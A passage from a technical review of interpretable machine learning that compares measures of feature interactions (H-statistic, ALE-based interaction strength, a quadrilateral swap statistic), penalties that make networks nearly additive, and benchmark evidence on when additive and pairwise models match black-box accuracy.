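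The additive fit has to be flexible enough, or the interaction share will include single-feature effects that the fit missed. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) measured interactions in neural networks by fitting single-split trees to the predictions, then deeper trees to what was left. With only 100 cases, the shallow trees underfitted and the method overestimated the higher-order interactions, but it was much more accurate with 10,000.

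Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, build the additive approximation from accumulated local effects (ALE). For each value of a feature, ALE takes the cases nearby, measures how a small step in that feature changes their predictions, and averages the changes. Adding these averages up along the feature's range gives its curve. Their interaction strength is

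IAS = Σ(f(xᵢ) − f_ALE(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f_ALE is the sum of the curves and f̄ is the mean prediction. With independent features this equals the interaction share. With dependent features the ALE curves may not be the best additive fit, so IAS can be larger.

On data about the age of abalones, a random forest and a support vector machine had the same squared error, 4.6, but interaction strengths of 0.30 and 0.12, so a modeller could choose the support vector machine without losing accuracy. On wine quality data, limiting interactions increased the error. The most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64, while the best model with a strength of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines pairs and higher-order interactions in a single number. *midr* separates them with its uninterpreted variation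 ratio, the share of the predictions' variation that terms up to a chosen order leave out. Comparing the ratio for curves alone with the ratio for curves and pairs shows how much the pairs add.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measures one pair at a time. It uses partial dependence, the average prediction after giving every case the same value of a feature (F_j) or of two features (F_jk). After shifting each function to average zero,

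H²_jk = Σ[F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

This is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that comes from their interaction. A related version measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together, and divides by the variance of the whole model's predictions. The documentation of the R package *hstats* describes that version as the proportion of prediction variability explained by interactions on the feature.

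The pairwise version divides by the pair's own effect, so a high value doesn't mean that the interaction matters to the model. If two features hardly affect the predictions, the denominator is close to zero and tiny fluctuations can produce a large H². Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) demonstrated this in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* with a random forest and 1,000 simulated cases. Only x₁ and x₂ interacted, and five of the ten features were pure noise. H² was high for the true pair, but also for many pairs of noise features. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a worse result with boosted trees on data from the same formula, where two pairs of noise features ranked highest and the true pair did not stand out.

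Inglis and colleagues dropped the denominator and took the square root of the average numerator, which removed most of the false interactions. But when they made x₄ and x₅ strongly correlated (about 0.92), the corrected version still showed a false interaction between them. Partial dependence is part of the problem because it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) says the H-statistic inherits this weakness. *REPID* (2022) proves that main effects also influence H², so two equally large interactions can get different scores.

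H² is rarely exactly zero on real data, even without a true interaction, so Friedman and Popescu estimate how large it gets by chance. They fit an additive model and add its shuffled errors back to its predictions, which gives an artificial outcome without interactions. They then retrain the full model on this outcome, compute H² again, and repeat the process. On their simulated data with 100 features, ten repetitions were enough to identify the three-way interaction and the separate pair, with no sign of interactions among the other features they examined.

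### Swapping one feature between two cases

Di Cecco measures interactions with four predictions. Take two cases, x and x̃, and swap their values of feature i. Call the altered cases x′ and x̃′. The quadrilateral statistic is

Q_i = f(x) − f(x′) − f(x̃′) + f(x̃)

In an additive model, f(x) − f(x′) and f(x̃′) − f(x̃) both equal f_i(x_i) − f_i(x̃_i), because only feature i changes, so Q_i is zero. Conversely, if Q_i is zero for every feature and every pair of cases, and all combinations of values are possible, then changing a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. We can therefore write f(x) as a constant plus one term per feature by changing the features one at a time from a fixed reference case to x.

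In the house models, swapping sizes between the big house in the good location and the small house in the bad location gives Q = 300 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 0 for the additive model and Q = 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 100 for the other model (in thousands). For AND, the cases (1, 1) and (0, 0) give Q = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while (1, 1) and (0, 1) give Q = 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. Q is nonzero only if the two cases differ in both features. If the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, a quarter of random pairs differ in both, so the average of Q² is 0.25, which is four times the interaction's variance of 0.0625. In general, with independent features, the average of Q_i² is four times the variance of all interactions that involve feature i.

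In PIE, the additive part cancels out of Q_i, and so do any single-feature effects in the trees. Q_i therefore directly measures the interactions in the black-box term, however training has divided the prediction between the additive part and the trees.

Mixed second derivatives, the textbook way to detect an interaction between numerical features, fail for many neural networks. A common type of network is built from the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, and consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND exactly when both features are 0 or 1. Its slope in x₁ is 0 on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 1 on the other, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Yet its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line, where it doesn't exist. A calculation at individual points almost always misses the crease, but the four corners of a quadrilateral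 can lie on both sides of it.

Earlier methods smooth the network before differentiating it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with a rounded version, and *SmoothHess* (2023) uses Gaussian noise. The quadrilateral needs no smoothing and also works for trees, whose predictions change in steps. But most of Di Cecco's networks use a smooth building block, so the experiments don't test this advantage directly.

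The table gives each measure for four examples. For comparison, it lists 1 − π instead of π, and the average of Q² for x₁ divided by four times the variance of the predictions.

| Measure | Additive model with a constant of 0.5 in the black box | AND | AND plus a large effect of a third feature | x₁x₂ with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − π | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Interaction share | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
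| Interaction strength (IAS) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| H² of the pair | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled quadrilateral | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.20 |

These values are calculated exactly. The outcome's variance is set to 1 in the first example, the features are independent in the AND examples, and the features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the last. The π-scores assume perfect predictions and, except in the first example, the best possible additive part. In the last column, the correlation lets an additive model predict much of the product. The interaction share reflects this, but H² and the quadrilateral do not, because they also evaluate the function on feature combinations that are rare in the data. The interaction share is better for describing how predictions vary among real cases, and the other two are better for studying what would happen if someone changed one feature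 alone.

### Discouraging interactions during training

A modeller can also make the interactions smaller during training. For trees, Friedman and Popescu suggest favouring splits on features already used higher up the same branch. The software multiplies the estimated benefit of such a split by a number greater than 1, so a new feature enters the branch only if it is clearly better. This mainly discourages false interactions between correlated features.

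Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values of a network to zero during training, has a similar effect. If each input is dropped with probability p, all k features in an interaction remain with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.2, this is 80% for a single feature, 64% for a pair and 41% for four features. In experiments on pure noise, Lengerich and colleagues found that dropout reduced false high-order interactions the most. Weight decay and early stopping, two other common ways to prevent overfitting, did not specifically target interactions. But input dropout also shrinks single-feature effects, and more data doesn't remove this bias.

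Di Cecco penalises interactions directly by adding the quadrilateral statistic to the training loss:

average squared error + λ × average of Q_i²

At each step, the software pairs the cases in a batch at random and computes Q for four randomly chosen features. Single-feature effects always cancel in Q, so the penalty does not affect them.

The main experiment used California Housing and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained three times for each value of λ. The outcome has a variance of 1.31.

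| λ | Measured interaction (average Q²) | Squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

The mildest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and increased the error by 0.008. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions were redundant, because nearly additive functions could make almost the same predictions.

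Another explanation is that much of the measured interaction occurred where there is no data. Swapping the latitudes of a district in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles puts one of them in the Pacific Ocean. The training outcomes don't constrain the network's predictions there, but those predictions still count towards Q². If the features were independent and interacted only in pairs, an average Q² of 0.86 over eight features would mean interactions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the predictions. The nearly additive network explains 64% of the variation in house prices, compared with 72% for the original, so the interaction share on real cases is probably closer to 10%. Removing the interaction where there is no data still has some value, since a user might ask the model what happens if a single feature changes.

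The rise in error to 0.470 probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model additive. In the same paper, boosted trees with one split each, which are exactly additive, reached an error of 0.338. That is lower than the unpenalised one-layer network's error, although a two-layer network did better, with 0.282. So part of the rise must come from how hard it is for the one-layer network to represent a good additive function.

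### Results on other data

For the wider comparison, Di Cecco used two-layer networks and set λ to 1 on every dataset. The table gives squared errors averaged over three runs. The fifth column shows how much of the ordinary network's measured interaction remained, and the last column is for the additive trees.

| Dataset | Rows | Ordinary network | Penalised network | Interaction left | Additive trees |
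|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 1.6% | 0.338 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 26% | 0.412 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 2.7% | 4.71 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 22% | 13.27 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 21% | 32.3 |
| Daily bicycle rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 17% | 0.425 |

The penalty clearly increased the error on California Housing, the largest dataset. It reduced the error on wine, and in a separate test with ten runs, the error fell in every run for λ between 0.3 and 3. Di Cecco takes this to mean that the interactions were overfitting. A similar improvement on the concrete data mostly disappeared when the number of runs increased from three to ten. The differences on abalone and Boston are within the variation between runs. On concrete, the additive trees had half the error of either network, probably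 because the material's strength depends on sharp thresholds that trees fit easily.

The penalty worked best on three small medical datasets. For the two yes-or-no outcomes, it acted on the log-odds and removed 99.7% of the measured interaction.

| Dataset | Patients | Measure | Ordinary network | Penalised network | Additive trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression | 442 | squared error | 0.320 | 0.292 | 0.332 |
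| Pima diabetes | 768 | AUC | 0.812 | 0.838 | 0.839 |
| Heart disease | 303 | AUC | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.905 |

Di Cecco writes that every additive method beat the ordinary network on all three, but the additive trees had a slightly higher error than the network on diabetes progression. With so few patients, a flexible network can easily overfit, so other ways of restraining it might have helped as much. These results support trying an additive model when data are scarce, but they don't show that the diseases involve no interactions.

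### Choosing the penalty, and which interactions survive

The squared error and Q² have the same units, so a given λ has roughly the same effect whatever the scale of the outcome. Di Cecco suggests starting near the ratio of the unpenalised network's error to its average Q², and warns against choosing λ by accuracy alone. On California Housing, automatic tuning set λ to about 0.06 and reduced the error from 0.328 to 0.301, largely by making the model less additive. A modeller who wants a readable model should first decide how much interaction is acceptable, then look for the most accurate model within that limit.

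Tracking Q² for each feature during training also shows which interactions persist. On California Housing, Q² started at 0.90 for latitude and 0.011 for average household occupancy. After the penalty had reduced the total about 500-fold, latitude's value was 0.0007 and occupancy's was 0.0019, the largest of any feature.

An interaction's initial size is a weak and unreliable predictor of whether it survives penalised training. The first run on each of four datasets suggested no relationship, but with five runs per dataset, the rank correlation between initial and final values averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. Di Cecco therefore argues that rankings made after ordinary training are a poor guide to the interactions a penalised model will keep.

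Such rankings can still be a reasonable way to choose pair terms for a GA2M. Latitude and longitude together improve house price predictions, even though the penalty removed most of their interaction. An interaction can also survive the penalty without being useful for prediction. The final ranking compares very small remainders, and Di Cecco notes that a few extreme values of features such as occupancy can dominate the average.

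Di Cecco lists further limits. The experiments covered the full range of penalties on only a few datasets, and all the networks and tables were small. Random sampling keeps the measured interaction from falling much below 0.0001, so the penalty alone cannot make a network exactly additive. The penalty also roughly triples the training time, and its behaviour with many more features is unknown. The paper makes no claim about interactions outside the data, but what counts as outside is unclear because the swapped cases can be unrealistic.

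### What to report with a list of contributions

The most useful figures are the R² of the whole model, the R² of its additive part and the interaction share of its predictions. For the second house model after one round of penalised training, these are 1.00, 0.72 and 0.07. The black box therefore accounts for 28% of the variation, but interactions explain only 7%, a difference the π-score alone would not show. The other 21% consists of single-feature effects that a better split would make readable.

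The modeller should also name the data and the scale used to compute the interaction share, since both can change it, and say how the additive approximation was fitted. If the share is large, the modeller should then report how much remains after adding pair terms, and list the strongest pairs. H² can help find these pairs if the report also gives the unnormalised values and a reference from data without interactions. Inglis and colleagues recommend checking high scores against a plot of the pair. In their model of cervical cancer risk, one pair with a moderate score had a flat surface. The modeller should also report each prediction's interaction term beside its feature contributions, because a small average can hide a few cases with large interactions.

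## When additive and pairwise models match black-box accuracy

Benchmarks that compare many kinds of model on the same datasets show how much accuracy is lost when a model has no interactions, or only interactions between pairs of features. In the largest recent benchmarks, pairwise models are usually almost as accurate as boosted trees, but they fall far behind on a few datasets.

### Average results over many datasets

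Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Five of the alternatives were black boxes, including XGBoost. After an extensive search for good settings across 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that black boxes aren't always more accurate, but they could still be more accurate on average.

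Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, give a better idea of the average. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, all real prediction tasks with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random alternatives, then took a weighted average of the predictions from the best settings. They rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning on about ten datasets out of eleven. They also report how far the best model's error is below each model's, averaged over datasets.

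| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned and combined | Best model's error is lower by (default) | Best model's error is lower by (tuned and combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 21.0% | 14.9% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 | 9.0% | 7.6% |
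| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 12.4% | 6.4% |

With default settings, EBM, which includes pair terms, has almost the same rating as LightGBM. Tuning helps LightGBM much more than EBM and widens its lead to 240 points, which corresponds to winning on 80% of datasets. The margins are still small, since the last column implies that EBM's error is roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's on average.

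Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate black boxes on small tables. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces TabArena's June 2026 ranking for 36 small datasets, puts tuned LightGBM 253 points below the foundation model TabPFN-3. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports an overall win rate of about 83% for the newest foundation models on 189 classification tasks. These figures don't show the size of the margins, and the two TabArena rankings cover different datasets, so we can't add the gaps to estimate how far EBM trails TabPFN-3. But a pairwise model that matches boosted trees may now be well short of the best available accuracy.

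Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested CoGA2M, a spline model that includes every pair of features without a selection step, on the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT. It came 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification, although it was untuned and the other models had been tuned. Single-feature curves alone did worse in their experiments, and early tests with groups of three features showed no significant gain. Including every pair makes the model harder to read, since a reader would have to inspect a plot for each one.

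### Large differences between datasets

Thielmann and colleagues tuned several models on both kinds of outcome to compare them with NAMformer, their transformer with an additive part. The first table shows the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. The last column gives the best result among five models that don't limit interactions: XGBoost, an ordinary neural network, a plain transformer, NAMformer and Hi-NAM. Picking the best of the five on the test data makes the values in that column slightly too high.

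| Outcome to predict | Linear | GAM | EBM with pairs | Best without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 0.852 | 0.913 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Customer leaves a bank | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.781 |

Most of the improvement over a linear model comes from allowing single-feature effects to be nonlinear. Pairwise interactions add another 0.004 to 0.020 to the score, and going beyond pairs adds almost nothing. On Adult, EBM and XGBoost both score 0.927.

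The results for numerical outcomes vary much more. The next table gives squared errors, scaled so that predicting the average for every case gives an error of about 1. The last two columns, calculated from these errors, show how much of the variation explained by the best model the GAM fails to explain, and how much is still unexplained after adding pairs.

| Outcome to predict | GAM | EBM with pairs | Best without a limit | Missing from curves | Missing from curves and pairs |
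|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond prices | 0.066 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 5% | 1% |
| California house prices | 0.288 | 0.194 | 0.159 | 15% | 4% |
| House sales | 0.267 | 0.201 | 0.111 | 18% | 10% |
| Airbnb prices in Munich | 0.747 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 24% | 8% |
| K8 | 0.557 | 0.409 | 0.076 | 52% | 36% |

These percentages are rough estimates of the interaction share. They are too high where the GAM fitted its curves badly, which probably happened in Munich, where even a linear model had a lower error (0.726). The paper's row for an EBM with interactions switched off is probably mislabelled, because its errors nearly match the pairwise version's (0.411 against 0.409 on K8) and are far below the GAM's.

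K8 is the clear exception. Hi-NAM, which adds a single network over all features to a set of curves, has less than a fifth of the pairwise model's error. Thielmann and colleagues don't explain the label, but K8 is very likely kin8nm, a dataset for predicting the distance from the end of a simulated robot arm to a target from the angles of the arm's eight joints. Pairwise models also score similarly on the two. CoGA2M, the all-pairs model, has an R² of 0.611 on kin8nm, and the pairwise EBM's error on K8 corresponds to 0.591. LightGBM reaches 0.824 on kin8nm.

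The geometry explains why pairs aren't enough. In a flat arm, each joint turns everything beyond it, so the direction of the kth segment is the sum of the first k angles. The horizontal position of the end of the arm is

x = l₁ cos(θ₁) + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + … + l₈ cos(θ₁ + … + θ₈)

where l₁ to l₈ are the lengths of the segments. Suppose the angles are independent and uniform between −90° and 90°. Functional ANOVA then divides the variance of a single cosine as follows.

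| Angles inside the cosine | Single features | Pairs | Three or more features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| 3 | 11% | 73% | 17% |
| 4 | 5% | 54% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6% | 93% |

The real outcome mixes short and long sums, so a pairwise model can still explain more than half of it.

### Noise and sample size

Suppose the features can predict a share s of the outcome's variance, and interactions make up a share h of that predictable part. The best possible model then has an R² of s, and the best additive model has an R² of s(1 − h). The accuracy gap is therefore

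s − s(1 − h) = s × h

A small accuracy gap can mean that there are few interactions, or just that the outcome is hard to predict. Dropping interactions reduces R² by 0.13 in the California data and by only 0.08 in the Munich data, yet the estimated interaction share is larger in Munich because the features there explain only about a third of the variation in prices. Benchmarks report the gap, s × h, but someone reading a partly explained prediction cares more about the interaction share, h.

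Noise also makes interactions harder to learn. Fitting p extra coefficients by least squares adds roughly σ²p/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of cases, provided n is much larger than p. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a simple four-by-four table for each pair has nine free numbers once its row and column averages are set to zero, so p is 405. If an outcome has variance 1, with 0.7 from noise and 0.06 from pair interactions, then fitting the pairs on 2,000 cases adds about 0.14 to the error and removes 0.06, so leaving them out is more accurate. With 20,000 cases, the added error is about 0.014. The break-even point is near 4,700 cases. Penalties and pair selection reduce the added error, but including the pairs still helps only with enough cases.

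This agrees with Doohan, Kook and Burke's *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), which reviewed 143 papers comparing the two kinds of model on 430 datasets and found neither consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more predictors, though this advantage shrank over time. The evidence is observational, and large datasets differ from small ones in many other ways. Many of the papers also left out details of their data and networks, according to the journal version (2026).

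Two robot datasets also suggest that pairwise models do better relative to black-box models when the data is noisier. Both kin8nm and puma8NH come from simulated arms with eight nonlinear inputs, but puma8NH has more noise. On puma8NH, the pairwise model has an R² of 0.666, compared with 0.606 for LightGBM. The two simulations also have different outcomes, a distance and an acceleration, so noise may not fully explain the result.

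Tabular foundation models are pretrained on other tables, so they may need fewer cases than boosted trees to detect an interaction. If so, an additive model's success against boosted trees on a small dataset is weak evidence that interactions are absent. Foundation models could also be winning because they estimate single-feature effects better, and win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

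### The type and scale of the outcome

Accuracy gaps are consistently smaller for yes-or-no outcomes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tuned a range of interpretable models on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. In regression, EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly did best, and linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBM had only a slight advantage, and most other models, including logistic regression, performed similarly. The study tested no black boxes, so it shows how much flexibility helps interpretable models but not how much less accurate they are than black boxes.

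The accuracy measures partly explain this. Billa and colleagues score classification with F1, which depends only on the final yes or no. Predicting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 doesn't lower the score if both lead to "yes". Errors that leave the order of the predictions unchanged don't affect AUC. A yes-or-no outcome is also very noisy, because even a perfect model can only give a probability. An additive model can therefore match a black box on these scores while missing interactions that change individual probabilities.

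The scale of a numerical outcome can create or remove interactions. Thielmann and colleagues standardised California house prices but did not take their logarithms. Some of the 15% missing from the curves might disappear on a logarithmic scale, but a fair test would have to compare both scales on the same data.

### What the features measure

Whether each feature means something by itself matters more than the number of features. The arm data have only eight features, but an accurate model has to include interactions among many of them. A GAM nearly matched PIE on the crime data, which have 120 features.

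The flat arm shows this exactly. Replace the joint angles with the direction of each segment, φ₁ = θ₁, φ₂ = θ₁ + θ₂ and so on. The horizontal position becomes

x = l₁ cos(φ₁) + l₂ cos(φ₂) + … + l₈ cos(φ₈)

which is an additive model with no interactions at all. The squared distance to a target needs only curves and pairs, because squaring a sum of single-feature terms produces products of at most two of them. The distance itself is the square root of that, which brings back interactions among more features. So the same arm can require a large black box or none, depending on how someone records the angles and the outcome.

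Real datasets rarely allow such a clean test, but the extreme cases fit the pattern. In Ferrere and colleagues' models, main effects were nearly enough for the mushroom data but almost useless for poker hands, where a single card means little without the others. Credit data are closer to the mushroom data. Analysts design features such as payment history summaries to predict risk directly, and on the FICO data a GAM comes within 0.004 of the best AUC. Nobody has shown that the feature design causes this small gap, and noise in the outcome could also explain it.

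Spatial data often need interactions, but a reader can usually inspect them. Latitude or longitude alone gives little information about a neighbourhood, while a heat map of both can show the whole coast. This helps explain why adding pairs reduces the missing part in California from 15% to 4%. Physical systems differ too much for a general rule. In PIE's benchmark, pairs closed most of the gap between a GAM and PIE on a simulated power grid, but on the robot arm more than a third of the explained variation was still missing.

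As a wider check, Dimitriadis and colleagues report R² for LightGBM and the pairwise model CoGA2M on 40 regression datasets that have only numerical features. CoGA2M did better on 23 of them. It fell furthest behind LightGBM on the robot arm data, kin8nm, where the gap was 0.21. The next largest gaps were 0.11 on data from a sulphur recovery plant and 0.08 to 0.09 on three versions of the wine quality data. LightGBM's R² was below zero on three datasets, which is worse than predicting the average, so better settings would probably have helped it. Even so, a gap as large as the one on kin8nm seems to be rare.

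### Cases unlike the training data

Dimitriadis and colleagues also examined how well models predict new cases from a region that the training data don't cover. They used a search algorithm to cut connected regions out of each dataset, choosing regions where a simple model trained on the remaining cases predicted badly. They then trained CoGA2M and LightGBM on the remaining cases and tested them on the removed region.

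CoGA2M's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was 0.12. One explanation is that a new combination of values may still contain single values and pairs that appeared in the training data. Another, unrelated to interactions, is that splines continue smoothly across a gap while trees move in steps. Testing a pairwise model built from trees would help distinguish these explanations.

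The selection of datasets also favours CoGA2M. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out datasets where both models had a negative R² in the missing region. On two of the excluded datasets, both for predicting computer activity, CoGA2M's R² was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6. A pairwise model can therefore be more reliable than boosted trees in most unfamiliar regions but fail much worse in a few.

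### Text

Additive models are less suited to text than to tables. A column in a table has the same meaning in every row, but the fifth word of a sentence can be anything, and its effect depends on the words around it, as with "but" in Fumagalli and colleagues' example of a film review.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also create interactions when they combine words. An attention layer takes a weighted average of numbers that represent the words, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose "great" has the value 2, "good" 1 and "bad" −2, and all words get equal weight. Adding "good" to "great" lowers the average from 2 to 1.5, while adding "good" to "bad" raises it from −2 to −0.5. In an additive model, "good" would add 1 both times. The example shows that interactions arise even when the task has none, but it doesn't rule out a transformer that behaves additively, because later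 layers can partly correct for the averaging.

In Barbiero and colleagues' small language models, the readable part alone predicted far worse than an ordinary model. Either missing concepts or missing interactions could explain the gap. Still, a PIE-style model with words as features would probably rely on the black-box term for much of its accuracy.

### When to expect a small interaction term

The evidence suggests that the leftover will be small once a model includes pairwise interactions. For four of the five numerical outcomes above, curves and pairs missed 10% or less of what the best model explained, and Bénard's decompositions of boosted-tree models also support this. The known exceptions have features that mean little alone, such as joint angles or cards.

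PIE has no pair terms, so its black box has to model pairwise interactions as well as higher-order ones. Its interaction term should be small if each feature is informative by itself, or if someone has already combined the features that work together. The algebra of the robot arm proves that this can happen, but the evidence from real data is indirect, because it comes from comparing different datasets rather than changing the features within one dataset. Measuring the outcome on a scale where effects add up should also make the term smaller. This is mathematically certain, but these benchmarks don't show how much it helps in practice.

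Small samples, noisy outcomes and yes-or-no outcomes make it likely that an additive model will be about as accurate as a black box, but they don't imply a small interaction share. A flexible interaction term can even fit noise, which inflates that share. Di Cecco's results on three small medical datasets suggest that a modeller may then do better to leave out the black box.

Billa and colleagues could predict which interpretable model would do best on a regression dataset from simple properties, such as how far the outcome is from a linear function of the features. The same approach failed for classification. Fitting the models is a more direct test and takes little time. In TabArena, the median training time per 1,000 rows was about five seconds for a default EBM and two seconds for LightGBM. A modeller can fit curves alone, curves with pairwise interactions, and tuned boosted trees on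 the same data, and see how much accuracy each step adds before deciding whether to include a black-box term.

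## Why a small interaction term can still mislead

Even when interactions account for only 5% of the variance of a model's predictions, the feature contributions can mislead in two ways. They can misreport what the model computed in a few cases, because 5% is an average and interactions may dominate some individual predictions. They can also show effects that don't hold in the world. This can happen in a model with no interactions at all, because a model can divide the same effect among correlated features in many ways, and equally accurate models can have different curves.

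### Interactions concentrated in a few cases

Suppose that nine in ten patients take each of the two drugs that are harmful only in combination, and that taking one is independent of taking the other. The harm is then the AND function with p = 0.9, which has an interaction share of 5%.

| Drugs taken | Share of patients | Additive part | Interaction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
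| One | 18% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Neither | 1% | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

For patients who take neither drug, the additive part starts from the average harm of 0.81 and subtracts 0.81 for each missing drug. This gives −0.81, which is impossible for a harm between 0 and 1. The interaction adds 0.81 back, so for these patients it is as large as each main effect. They are 1% of the population but account for 81% of the interaction's variance.

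This is the reason to show the interaction term beside every prediction. A patient who sees two contributions totaling −0.81 and an interaction term of +0.81 can tell that the contributions alone don't add up to the prediction. PIE reports this term for every patient, whereas a purely additive model with an R² of 0.95 would still predict −0.81 for this patient without any warning.

Even when the interaction term is small for one prediction, the contributions may not show what would happen if a feature changed. For a patient who takes one drug, the interaction term is only −0.09. If the patient stops taking the drug, its contribution falls from 0.09 to −0.81, which suggests a large benefit. But the harm stays at zero, because the interaction term rises by the same 0.9.

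### Curves that apply under conditions

One remedy is to give a feature several curves, each for a different group of cases. In this example, two curves for the second drug are enough. The second drug adds 1 for patients who take the first drug and nothing for everyone else, so the model needs no interaction term.

Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023), in *Regionally Additive Models*, choose such groups automatically. They first train a neural network and compute how steeply its prediction changes with each feature in each case. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, this slope depends only on the feature's own value. They therefore divide the feature's range into bins and measure how much the slopes vary within them:

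H = √(Σ wₖ² σₖ²)

where wₖ is the width of bin k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the slopes in it. The algorithm tries splitting the cases on each of the other features and keeps the split that leaves the lowest H, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size. It repeats this up to three times, which gives at most eight groups per feature, and stops early if a split would reduce H by less than 20%. The last step fits an additive model with one curve per group.

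The table shows typical errors on two datasets, in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Dataset | GAM | GAM with groups | GA2M | GA2M with groups | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 0.734 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.412 | 0.389 |
| California Housing | 0.819 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.533 |

On the bicycle data, the algorithm made a single split, giving hour of the day one curve for working days and another for days off. That extra curve closed half the gap between the GAM and the neural network. On the California housing data, doubling the number of curves from 8 to 16 closed less than a quarter of the gap. The grouped GAM beat the GA2M there, but the GA2M seems to have been poorly fitted. Its squared error was about 0.60, while the pairwise EBM that Thielmann and colleagues trained on California house prices reached 0.194.

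*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces GADGET, which applies the same idea to explain an existing model. It computes how each case's prediction would change along a feature's range, then looks for groups of cases whose curves have similar shapes. Unlike Gkolemis and colleagues' method, it uses the same groups for all the features of interest. If it can split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest, enough splits will remove all the variation due to interactions.

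One application modeled the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants. Splitting the defendants into four groups by age and number of earlier crimes removed 86% of the variation due to interactions. On average, ethnicity made only a slight difference to the predicted risk, but the difference was larger for defendants over 32 with more than four earlier crimes and for younger defendants with few earlier crimes. An average over everyone would have understated the possible bias in both groups. These results describe the fitted model, not how the commercial score works or who reoffends.

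For a spam filter with 57 features, GADGET left 12 features to examine and removed 67% of the variation. Each of the 12 has up to five curves, though, because there were five groups. The splits can also be wrong when features are strongly correlated. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, GADGET split a neural network on the wrong feature in 30% of runs when it used partial dependence. It always split on the right one when it used accumulated local effects, which avoid unrealistic combinations of values.

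### Accuracy and number of plots

CALM, a model from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), makes predictions from such conditional curves:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ f_j^(r)(x_j)

The label r shows which group applies to feature j for a given case, and it depends only on the other features. By default, a group is defined by at most two conditions, so each feature has up to four curves. CALM takes its groups from a black-box model and keeps a feature's groups only if they improve how well the curves reproduce that model, raising R² by at least 0.01. This removes many duplicate splits, such as when an interaction between hour and working day could split the curves of both features.

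The evaluation covered 24 datasets and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation between test folds.

| Comparison | CALM better | No clear difference | CALM worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a GAM, 14 regression datasets | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| With a GAM, 10 classification datasets | 3 | 7 | 0 |
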